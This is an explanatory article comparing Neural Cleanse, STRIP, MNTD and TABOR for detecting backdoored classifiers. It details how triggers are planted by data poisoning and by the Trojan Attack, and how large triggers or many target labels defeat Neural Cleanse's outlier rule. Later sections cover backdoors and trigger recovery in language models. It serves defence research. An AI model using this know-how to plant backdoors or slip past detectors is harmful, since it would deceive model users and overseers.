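# Output-based detection of Trojaned neural networks: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, MNTD and TABOR compared

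## What is a Trojaned network, and what can its outputs reveal?

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a second of sound, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A Trojaned network does this normally unless its input contains a secret pattern, the trigger, in which case it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor or a Trojan. The threat arises because training a large network takes a lot of data and computing time, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. They receive a file of weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code.

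The standard image example is a traffic sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a sign detector to treat a small sticker as its trigger. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A trigger can also be a sound. Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, mixed a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, into recordings of single spoken words to make the network classify any word as "off". The tone lasted between 20 milliseconds and one second. Poisoning less than 1% of the training recordings was enough for attacks that succeeded up to 100% of the time. The trigger also worked when a loudspeaker played it to an Android phone running the Trojaned model.

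### Two ways of planting a backdoor

Gu and colleagues planted their Trojans by poisoning the training data, a method later papers call "BadNets". The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, which is the class the network should assign to any input containing the trigger. They stamp the trigger on a random share of the training images, change the labels of those images to the target, and train as usual. Because training reduces the error over all examples together, the network learns both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and target, with no change to its architecture. In the traffic-sign networks, where the trigger was a sticker, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present.

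The poisoned share of the training set can be small. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) used 10% to 20%, while *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) got a working backdoor in a digit classifier from 600 poisoned images out of about 50,000.

An attacker who never sees the training data can alter a finished model instead. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which the later literature calls the Trojan Attack. It has three steps:

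1. The attacker chooses the shape and position of the trigger, then selects a neuron inside the network that this region of the input influences strongly. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels inside the shape until the neuron's value is as high as possible. In one face-recognition model the value went from 0 to 107.
2. For every label, the attacker generates a substitute training image by adjusting the pixels of an average picture until the network assigns it to that label with high confidence. The results seldom look like the person concerned, but they serve for retraining.
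3. The attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output on pairs of images. The plain substitute keeps its own label, and the same image with the trigger gets the target label.

The attacker chooses the trigger's position and outline, but an algorithm computes the pattern inside. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to speech. The Trojaned network classified a recording of the number 5 as 7 when a short burst of vocal noise was added, although the two versions sound nearly the same to a person.

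### Why clean test data does not expose it

Four public datasets recur in the tests of detectors:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes.
- GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark, holds about 52,000 colour images of 43 kinds of sign.
- Speech Commands holds one-second recordings of single words such as "yes", "stop" and "left"; most tests use ten of the words.

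A careful customer tests the model on held-back labelled examples and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. Gu and colleagues include passing this check as a condition in their description of the attack. The attacker can meet it easily because the held-back examples contain no triggers and most of the poisoned training set consists of ordinary, correctly labelled examples, so the network learns to classify the kind of inputs the customer will try. The figures below come from networks with BadNets-style backdoors. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wants.

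| Task and source | Accuracy of a clean model | Accuracy of the Trojaned model on clean inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US traffic signs, yellow square (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| MNIST, white square (Wang and colleagues) | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
| GTSRB, white square (Wang and colleagues) | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger (Gao and colleagues) | 88.27% | 87.23% | 100% |

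Speech models follow the same pattern. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, replaced a short stretch of each poisoned Speech Commands recording with noise. Accuracy on clean recordings fell from 83.43% to 83.20%, and the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time. Liu and colleagues report a larger drop for the Trojan Attack, 3 percentage points on clean speech, with every triggered recording misclassified as intended.

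A customer could notice an accuracy loss of that size by comparing the model with a clean copy, but usually has no such copy. The customer also can't tell what accuracy to expect from the dataset alone. On CIFAR-10, the clean models trained by Xu and colleagues reach only 61% accuracy, while those trained by Gao and colleagues reach 88%, because the two groups trained different networks on different amounts of data.

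### The trigger as a formula

Wang and colleagues write the act of adding a trigger as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the clean input, x′ is the triggered one, and Δ is the pattern, an array of colour values the same size as the image. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original pixel, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1. For example, if a dark pixel has value 0.2 and the pattern is white, with value 1, a mask value of 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, which brightens the pixel slightly.

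The size of a trigger is measured by the sum of its mask values. An opaque 4-by-4-pixel square has size 16, whatever its colour.

Xu and colleagues add a separate symbol for transparency, which is equivalent to choosing mask values below 1. Their formula can describe many kinds of trigger. For a small opaque patch, the mask is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For a faint picture spread over the whole image, the mask has the same low value everywhere. For sound, the mask marks the stretch of time that the trigger occupies.

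Although an attacker may need only mask values of zero and one, fractional values also let a defender search for an unknown trigger by adjusting the mask little by little, which is how trigger reconstruction works.

### Kinds of backdoor

The formula describes how the attacker changes the input, but not which label the model should then output. In an all-to-one attack, triggered inputs of every class go to a single target label. This is the most common design in the literature, and most detectors are designed for it. In an all-to-all attack, triggered inputs of each class go to another class, for example from class i to class i+1, with the last class wrapping round to the first. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way, and it assigned more than 99% of triggered digits to the intended label. Triggered inputs in such a model are spread across the labels, so searching for one suspicious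 label is unlikely to reveal much.

A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from chosen classes. If every training image with the trigger has the target label, the network tends to respond to the trigger on any input, so Gao and colleagues also stamped it on images from the other classes and kept their correct labels. In their CIFAR-10 example, with seven source classes and "horse" as the target, the trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks.

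All of these can use one fixed pair of mask and pattern, but a sample-specific trigger uses a pattern that changes from input to input. A recent attack on speech models adds no pattern at all. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned transcription models so that one person's natural voice sets off the backdoor. On the Whisper-medium model, the attack worked on 90.2% of new recordings of the target speaker and misfired on 1.7% of recordings of other people. Every recording differs, and no single m and Δ would turn one speaker's voice into another's. The attack still fits the original definition by Gu and colleagues, which counts any secret property of the input that the attacker selects as a trigger.

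### What a detector decides, and how to score it

A backdoor that doesn't show up on clean test data is still part of the function the network computes, so better-chosen inputs may reveal it. For example, with an all-to-one backdoor, one small change is enough to make the network give inputs from every other class the same label. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut and expect a clean network to need much larger changes.

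Detectors look for such traces at two levels. Model-level detection tests the network itself, normally once, before anyone relies on it. Input-level detection tests each input while the network is in use. It can catch an attack in progress, but it adds computation to every prediction.

Neural Cleanse is a model-level method that searches, label by label, for the smallest pattern that sends clean inputs to that label, and flags the model if one label needs an unusually small pattern. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) present TABOR as an improvement on Neural Cleanse. It runs a similar search but adds penalties for implausible triggers and scores the results differently. STRIP is an input-level method that blends each incoming image with several clean ones and flags the image if the predictions hardly vary. MNTD, by Xu and colleagues, is also a model-level method. It trains a meta-classifier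 to distinguish Trojaned models from clean ones by their outputs on a few chosen queries.

The level also affects how researchers report success. For STRIP, Gao and colleagues report two error rates. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. Because most inputs are clean, even a low FRR can produce many false alarms. At an FRR of 1%, a system that handles 10,000 clean images a day produces about 100 false alarms daily.

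Xu and colleagues report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a random Trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing yields 50%. They usually test 256 Trojaned models against 256 clean ones, which makes 65,536 pairs, and an AUC of 97% means that the detector ranks about 97% of those pairs correctly. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a user with a single suspect model still has to choose a threshold, and a high AUC does not indicate which one to use.

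### What "output-based" can mean

All four methods need some clean inputs but not the poisoned training data, which an attacker is unlikely to share. They differ in the access they need to the model under test.

With the least demanding kind of access, to output probabilities, the defender sends an input and reads the probability of each label. Gradients require more access. They measure how much an output would change if each input value changed slightly, and an optimiser uses them to decide which way to adjust a candidate trigger. Software normally computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through every layer and so needs the weights, even if the defender never looks at them. With full access to the weights, a defender can also read the activity of individual neurons or retrain parts of the network.

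Gao and colleagues list Neural Cleanse as black-box, while Xu and colleagues say it does not work with black-box access, because the two groups define the term differently. Gao and colleagues call a method white-box if it reads the network's inner neurons, which the detection step of Neural Cleanse does not do. Xu and colleagues define black-box access as only queries and output probabilities. Neural Cleanse does not meet this stricter definition, because Wang and colleagues search for triggers with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and assume that the defender holds the trained network.

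TABOR is harder to classify because two statements within its paper seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues assume a user who sees only the model's output probabilities and knows nothing of its weights, and they say this guarantees that the method works on a black-box model. Later they solve their search problem by gradient descent, again with Adam. Both statements could be true if the defender estimated the gradients from queries, by changing one input value at a time and recording how the output changes. For a 32 by 32 colour image, this takes 3,072 extra queries per image at each search step, and for the 224 by 224 images they also use, it takes 150,528. More efficient methods need fewer queries, but Guo and colleagues don't mention estimating gradients when they describe their solver, so TABOR as described needs access to the gradients themselves.

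MNTD also uses gradients, but it takes them from shadow models rather than the suspect model. Shadow models are small networks that the defender trains and therefore has complete access to. Xu and colleagues tune their queries on these networks, then send the ten finished queries to the suspect model, which returns probabilities. Text classifiers are an exception because the defender has to feed the queries in after the layer that turns words into numbers. STRIP needs only the suspect model's predictions for its blended images.

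"Output-based" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, the defender sees only the suspect model's output probabilities, which is true of STRIP and, for images and sound, of MNTD. In the loose sense, the method judges the model by its predictions rather than its inner neurons, regardless of what access it needs to find revealing inputs. This sense also includes Neural Cleanse and TABOR. A customer who has downloaded the model file can run all four methods, while one who can reach the model only through a web service that returns probabilities can run STRIP and MNTD, but not the two reconstruction methods, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, as published.

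## How does Neural Cleanse find a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger?

A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and an all-to-one backdoor creates a shortcut from every other region into the target label's region. Neural Cleanse looks for that shortcut by measuring how much inputs must change for the model to assign them each label.

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of a backdoor with two inequalities. For any label i, let δ(i) be the size of the smallest change that moves clean inputs of every other class to i, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. If t is the target label, then δ(t) ≤ |T|, because the trigger itself is such a change. For every clean label i, δ(i) should be much larger than |T|. The first inequality follows from the definition of a working all-to-one trigger. The second is an assumption about how networks behave, and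 it can be wrong if the trigger is large or if a small change is enough to move inputs to a clean label.

### The search for one label

The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the search runs once for each label. It uses the formula for adding a trigger, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, and looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction for an image with the candidate trigger, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to label t. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The term |m|, the L1 norm of the mask, is the trigger size. The number λ sets how much classification loss the search accepts in exchange for a smaller trigger.

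For a 32 by 32 colour image, the search adjusts 1,024 mask values, which the three colour channels share, and 3,072 colour values. The steps are:

1. Apply the current mask and pattern to clean images and compute the network's probability for label t on each.
2. Let Adam use the gradients of the objective to adjust every mask and colour value slightly. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Check how many images now receive label t, and adjust λ so that more than 99% of them do. A lower λ allows a larger trigger that works more often, while a higher λ forces a smaller one.
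4. Repeat until the objective stops improving, then record the size of the mask.

The L1 norm applies the same penalty, λ, to each unit of mask, wherever it lies. A pixel stays in the mask only if reducing its mask value slightly would raise the classification loss by more than it lowers the penalty. The search therefore removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

The 99% rule makes the sizes comparable, because every label's trigger has to reach the same success rate. Wang and colleagues found that detection depended little on the exact threshold. Under this rule, the search tends to find a working trigger for every label, even in a clean network, so only the trigger's size can indicate a backdoor. For example, in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), Neural Cleanse produced triggers with success rates above 99% for both clean and Trojaned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

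### Comparing the labels

The searches give one norm per label, and the next step is to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. The mean and standard deviation are a poor yardstick because the outlier itself distorts both. Wang and colleagues use medians instead:

anomaly index = |norm − median norm| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the norms from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. An unusually large norm only means the label is hard to reach.

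Suppose the searches on a ten-label network return these invented norms:

12, 60, 64, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85, 90

The median is 73.5, halfway between 72 and 75. The distances from it, in order, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 9.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5 and 61.5, so the MAD is 8 and the scaled MAD is 11.86. The label with norm 12 has an index of 61.5 / 11.86, or about 5.2, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The next smallest norm, 60, has an index of 1.1. If the index used the mean and standard deviation instead of the median and scaled MAD, the label with norm 12 would have an index of 2.7, because its norm lowers the mean and more than doubles the standard deviation.

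If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the first norm were 55 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would not change, but the index would fall to 18.5 / 11.86, or about 1.6. The detector would miss the backdoor, although the target label would still have the smallest norm. In this network, it would miss any backdoor whose reconstructed trigger had a norm above about 50. This cut-off depends on how widely the clean labels' norms vary. If the other nine norms were the whole numbers from 70 to 78, a norm of 55 would have an index of 5.0.

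Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. This reading is generous, because about 5% of ordinary values in a normal distribution lie that far from the centre, half of them on the small side. A network with hundreds of clean labels could therefore exceed the threshold by chance.

### Why two labels are too few

For a network with only two labels, such as one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, the index never reaches the threshold. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, give a short proof. Call the two norms a and b, with a smaller than b. Their median is (a + b)/2, and both norms lie (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is therefore also (b − a)/2, and the index of the smaller norm is

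[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With only two labels, the difference between their norms cancels out of the anomaly index, so norms of 1 and 1,000 give the same index as norms of 70 and 71. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every binary classifier as clean. The search may still have found the trigger, but the outlier rule has no majority of clean labels to compare it with. A defender could compare the norms with those of clean networks trained for the same task, if available.

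The proof does not apply to three labels, but the verdict still depends heavily on how close together the norms of the two clean labels are. The median is the middle norm, and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring norms. Norms of 12, 60 and 90 give an index of 1.1, which is too low to flag the backdoor, whereas norms of 12, 70 and 78 give 4.9, which is high enough.

### The tests on six Trojaned networks

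Wang and colleagues tested the method on six Trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. They trained four of the Trojaned networks themselves with BadNets-style poisoning, one each on MNIST, GTSRB and the face datasets YouTube Face (1,283 people) and PubFig (65 people). Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognisers with 2,622 labels from the Trojan Attack work. Their triggers covered 7% of the image.

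All six Trojaned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they ran the search on half of the test images instead of the training images, which is closer to a customer's situation. They also replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in the four networks they had trained, and again detected every backdoor. Six networks are a small sample, but other groups, including Guo and colleagues in their work on TABOR, have since tested the method on more networks.

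The method was less precise at identifying the target label. It flagged 23 clean labels along with the true target on YouTube Face, and one clean label along with the target on Trojan Square. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 29 of the 1,282 clean labels in the YouTube Face network would fall below the threshold by chance. But no label fell below it in the clean version of the network, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

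Wang and colleagues argue that these false flags do little harm, since the flagged labels really are easier to reach than others and a user benefits from knowing it. Later evidence from a multi-year US intelligence research programme on Trojan detection partly supports them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that networks often learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these "natural Trojans" too. A small reconstructed trigger is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but weaker evidence that somebody planted it.

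### How closely the reconstruction matches the trigger

The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the attackers' own, with success rates above 97.5% on all six networks, but they did not always look like the originals. To calculate the last column of the table, Wang and colleagues found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the original trigger, and the 1% that responded most to the reconstructed one. They then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set.

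| Network | Original trigger size | Reconstructed trigger size | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets-style networks, the reconstruction appeared in the same corner as the original trigger and roughly resembled the square, though some pixels were missing or differed in colour. This is partly because the objective removes redundant pixels, and partly because the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour.

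In the two Trojan Attack networks, the reconstructed trigger was six to eleven times smaller than the original, appeared in a different part of the image and activated mostly different neurons. Wang and colleagues think that retraining around a few chosen neurons also disturbs others, so that many different patterns set off the backdoor. The search then finds the smallest of them. The reconstructed trigger is enough to detect the backdoor, but a defender can't assume that it matches the one the attacker will use.

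### The cost of searching every label

The computing time grows with the number of labels. On YouTube Face, one search took 14.6 seconds on average on an Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, and all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. For larger networks such as the two Trojan Attack models, the full procedure could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues therefore devised a version that needs less computation. Most searches find an approximate trigger within the first few iterations and spend the rest refining it, so a short run is enough to rank the labels by norm. They end the short run when more than 50 of the 100 labels with the smallest norms stay the same between iterations, ten times in a row. They then complete the search for those 100 labels, and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of norms.

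On YouTube Face, the short run took 35 minutes and the remaining searches took 44, for a total of 75% less time than the full procedure. The anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full procedure, and the shorter version flagged 9 clean labels instead of 23. The two Trojan Attack results above come from this version.

### Large triggers and many target labels

The simplest way for an attacker to raise the target label's norm is to use a bigger trigger. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 by 14, about 19% of the image, the target label's norm was similar to the other labels' norms and the index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

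The datasets differ because of their clean labels. The more labels a network has, the larger the change needed to send all inputs to a clean one, so a larger trigger can still stand out as unusually small. Wang and colleagues note that people notice large triggers more easily, but concede that an attacker might find a way to make one inconspicuous. An obvious way to try is a faint pattern over the whole picture.

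An attacker can also plant several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target label. The median is a sound reference only while most labels are clean. If the attacker in the worked example also targets the labels with norms 60, 64 and 70, reducing their norms to 13, 14 and 15, the index of the label with the smallest norm falls from 5.2 to 3.0. If the attacker adds a fifth target, reducing its norm from 72 to 16, the median drops to 45.5, midway between the targeted and clean labels. The index then falls to 0.7 because every label is far from the median.

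In tests by Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse became unreliable when too many labels had backdoors. It could detect backdoors for up to 3 of the 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor. An attacker could exceed these limits on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, where the networks could learn a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy. On YouTube Face, the average attack success rate started to fall once more than 15.6% of the labels were targets.

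In these cases the outlier rule failed, but the search still produced useful results. On GTSRB, the reconstructed triggers for all the target labels had smaller norms than those for the clean labels, and they resembled the original triggers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye, or repair every label without relying on the outlier rule. When they had planted backdoors for all 43 GTSRB labels, repairing every label cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

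When several triggers lead to the same target label, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with nine triggers for one label, each a white square in a different position. A single run detected and repaired one trigger. After three rounds of detection and repair, the success rate of all nine was below 5%. The standard search can also overlook source-specific backdoors, so Wang and colleagues propose a separate search for each pair of source and target labels.

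### Removing the backdoor

The repair that worked best is unlearning, which trains the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger. Wang and colleagues take a clean sample of one-tenth of the training data, or all of it for the small PubFig dataset. They stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the sampled images, keep the correct labels, and train the network on the sample for one pass. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger before and after unlearning, along with a control trained on clean images only.

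| Network | Before | After unlearning with the reconstructed trigger | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Attack success fell to 6.7% or less in every network. The largest loss of accuracy on clean inputs was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB, and four of the networks became more accurate. In the control, training on clean data alone barely weakened BadNets-style backdoors, so the reconstructed trigger is essential for removing them. A little clean training is enough to disrupt the Trojan Attack, because it depends on a few carefully tuned neurons.

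A second repair, pruning, switches off the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger. It takes less computation, but it relies on the reconstructed trigger closely matching the attacker's. On Trojan Square, switching off 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the reconstructed trigger would wrongly conclude that it had largely worked.

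Wang and colleagues also used the same neurons to filter incoming images, flagging any that activated them strongly. When the filter was set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images (an FRR of 5%), it let through fewer than 1.63% of triggered images on the four BadNets-style networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan Attack networks.

Unlearning tolerates a poor reconstruction much better. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that when the defender knows the target label, unlearning with randomly generated images instead of the trigger still cuts attack success below 30%. That rate is too high for a safe system, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that no weakness remains.

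### Trigger reconstruction in 2025 and 2026

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection contests, especially as the models grew larger, though it takes a lot of computing. The reconstructed trigger for a clean label can also have a small norm, because a small patch of the label's typical features, such as part of a dog's face, is enough to make the network classify an image as a dog. Newer versions try to make the search less likely to mistake such ordinary features for a trigger.

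*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) adds a third term to the Neural Cleanse objective to counter this. The term penalises triggered images for resembling clean images of label t in the network's last convolutional layer. An attacker's trigger rarely needs to look like the target class, so the penalty should raise the norms for clean labels more than the norm for the target.

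In tests on CIFAR-10 networks with an all-to-one backdoor, where the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, this raised correct detections from 90% to 100%. The method still wrongly flagged 30% of clean networks, about the same as before. It also uses the network's internal features, so it no longer relies on predictions alone.

Text is harder to search than images because an optimiser can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but there are no intermediate values between one word and the next. As Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 30,000^k possible triggers of k tokens. For three tokens, this is 27 trillion.

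Words that naturally suggest a label also create false triggers. Li, Yang and colleagues (*CSO-LLM*, 2026) poisoned a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" triggered the "positive" label. When they ranked single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards that label, "seriously" came 830th, behind words such as "effective" and "infectious". Adding a penalty like the one for images raised "seriously" to second.

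The full search builds a phrase one token at a time and keeps the 20 best candidates at each step. On Qwen3-4B, a language model fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics, it detected 9 or 10 of the 10 Trojaned models in each setting and wrongly flagged one of 10 clean ones. For the three-token trigger, it recovered 25 of 30 tokens in one setting and all 30 in the other. One scan of a smaller model took about 23 hours on an A100 graphics processor. A faster version takes 20 minutes but doesn't recover the phrase.

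These models still choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a chatbot writes free text, so it has no short list of possible targets to test one by one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. They prompt a model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, under 510 sampling settings, and collect what it writes. They treat fragments that recur in this text as candidate triggers.

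The scanner ranks the candidates by three signs of a backdoor: the candidate receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, it makes the model's next words more predictable, and it makes them differ from the model's usual answer. The scanner then tests whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues or others had trained to give a fixed hostile reply, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It needs the model's files because it reads attention patterns, and it mainly covers fixed trigger phrases.

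*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from and ranks every token by how strongly the difference acts on it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger.

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor, so the memorisation approach would have little relevant text to use. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity, assuming that the defender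 already knows the harmful behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

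## What does TABOR change, and does it detect more?

A trigger search returns a pattern even for clean labels, because a deep network's loss has many local minima and the optimiser settles in one of them. Neural Cleanse tells the real trigger from these false ones by size alone, which Guo and colleagues think is not enough. TABOR penalises other signs of a false pattern during the search, then scores the results on more than their size.

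Guo and colleagues ran the search on one clean and one Trojaned traffic-sign network to find out what false patterns look like. Some patterns were pixels scattered over the image. Others were very large and usually did not overlap the attacker's trigger. A third group was compact and plausibly sized but covered the traffic sign itself. The pattern for the true target label did cover the attacker's trigger, but it also extended beyond it.

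The search formula Guo and colleagues give for this study leaves out Neural Cleanse's size penalty. If they ran it as written, this may have caused some of the oversized patterns.

### The four penalties

For each label t, TABOR minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

over the clean images x, where x′ is the image with the candidate trigger, as in Neural Cleanse. The first penalty is for large triggers:

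R₁ = λ₁·E(m) + λ₂·E(Δ′), with Δ′ = (1 − m)·Δ

E is the elastic net, the sum of the L1 norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares). Δ′ is the part of the colour pattern that the mask leaves out. Penalising it removes stray colours outside the trigger and discourages half-transparent pixels. A white pixel with a mask value of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the L1 norm of Δ′, while an opaque one adds nothing.

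The second penalty is for scattered triggers:

R₂ = λ₃·s(m) + λ₄·s(Δ′)

Here s is the sum of the squared differences between each value and its neighbours to the right and below. It can differ between masks with the same L1 norm, such as three opaque masks of 16 pixels, which all have an L1 norm of 16. If the pixels are isolated from each other and from the image border, s is 64, because each has four empty neighbours. For a 4-by-4 square in the middle of the image, s is 16. For the same square in a corner, s is 8, because two of its sides lie on the border. The penalty therefore favours compact triggers, especially in corners.

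The third penalty deals with patterns that cover the object:

R₃ = λ₅·ℓ(y, f((1 − m)·x))

The term is the network's loss on the true label y when the trigger area is blacked out. This loss is high if the mask covers the traffic sign and low if the mask is in a corner, where it leaves the sign visible.

The fourth penalty is meant to trim a trigger that is larger than it needs to be. It comes from explainable AI, where a common technique looks for the smallest set of pixels that produces the same prediction on its own. If M₁ marks those pixels, the penalty is λ₆·ℓ(t, f(x′·M₁)). In a triggered image, the trigger should be what decides the label, so Guo and colleagues set M₁ equal to the mask m. This gives

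x′·m = (1 − m)·m·x + m²·Δ

If every mask value is 0 or 1, then (1 − m)·m is 0 and m² equals m. The original image drops out, leaving

R₄ = λ₆·ℓ(t, f(m·Δ))

The network must now assign the target label to the trigger alone on a black background. The simplified expression equals the full one only when the mask is binary, but a gradient search passes through fractional values. At a mask value of 0.5, the full expression keeps a quarter of the image and a quarter of the pattern, while the simplified one keeps half of the pattern and none of the image.

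### Setting the six weights

TABOR adjusts the weights λ₁ to λ₆ automatically:

1. Start with small weights, so that the penalties have little influence, and solve for a trigger.
2. Stamp the trigger on clean images and measure how often the network misclassifies them.
3. If the rate reaches a set threshold, multiply all six weights by a fixed factor. Otherwise, divide them by it.
4. Repeat until the penalty terms stop changing.

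Because all six weights change together, their ratios stay as the defender first set them. Guo and colleagues chose the settings by hand for each dataset. Relative to λ₆, the weight on mask size was 1,000 times larger for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than for GTSRB. For both datasets, λ₅, the weight on the penalty for covering the object, was 10,000 times smaller than λ₆. Both λ₅ and λ₆ multiply a classification loss, so this penalty probably had little effect.

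Guo and colleagues tested how much the settings matter by trying two values for each weight, in all combinations, on one GTSRB network with an 8-by-8 square trigger. The changes made almost no difference to detection, but a test on a single easy trigger can't show whether the settings would work on a new dataset.

### The new score

After the search, TABOR has one candidate trigger per label. It replaces the L1 norm with the score

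A = log(|F| / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

F is a map with a 1 wherever m·Δ is above 0 and a 0 elsewhere, and d is the width of the image in pixels. The first term measures how much of the image the trigger covers, and the second how scattered it is. The other three are success rates:

- a₁ is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies once they carry the trigger.
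- a₂ is the accuracy on triggered images after cropping the trigger out.
- a₃ is the accuracy when the network sees only the important pixels of the triggered images.

A real trigger should be small and compact, with all three rates high, so its score should be low. TABOR then applies Neural Cleanse's median-based outlier rule to the scores.

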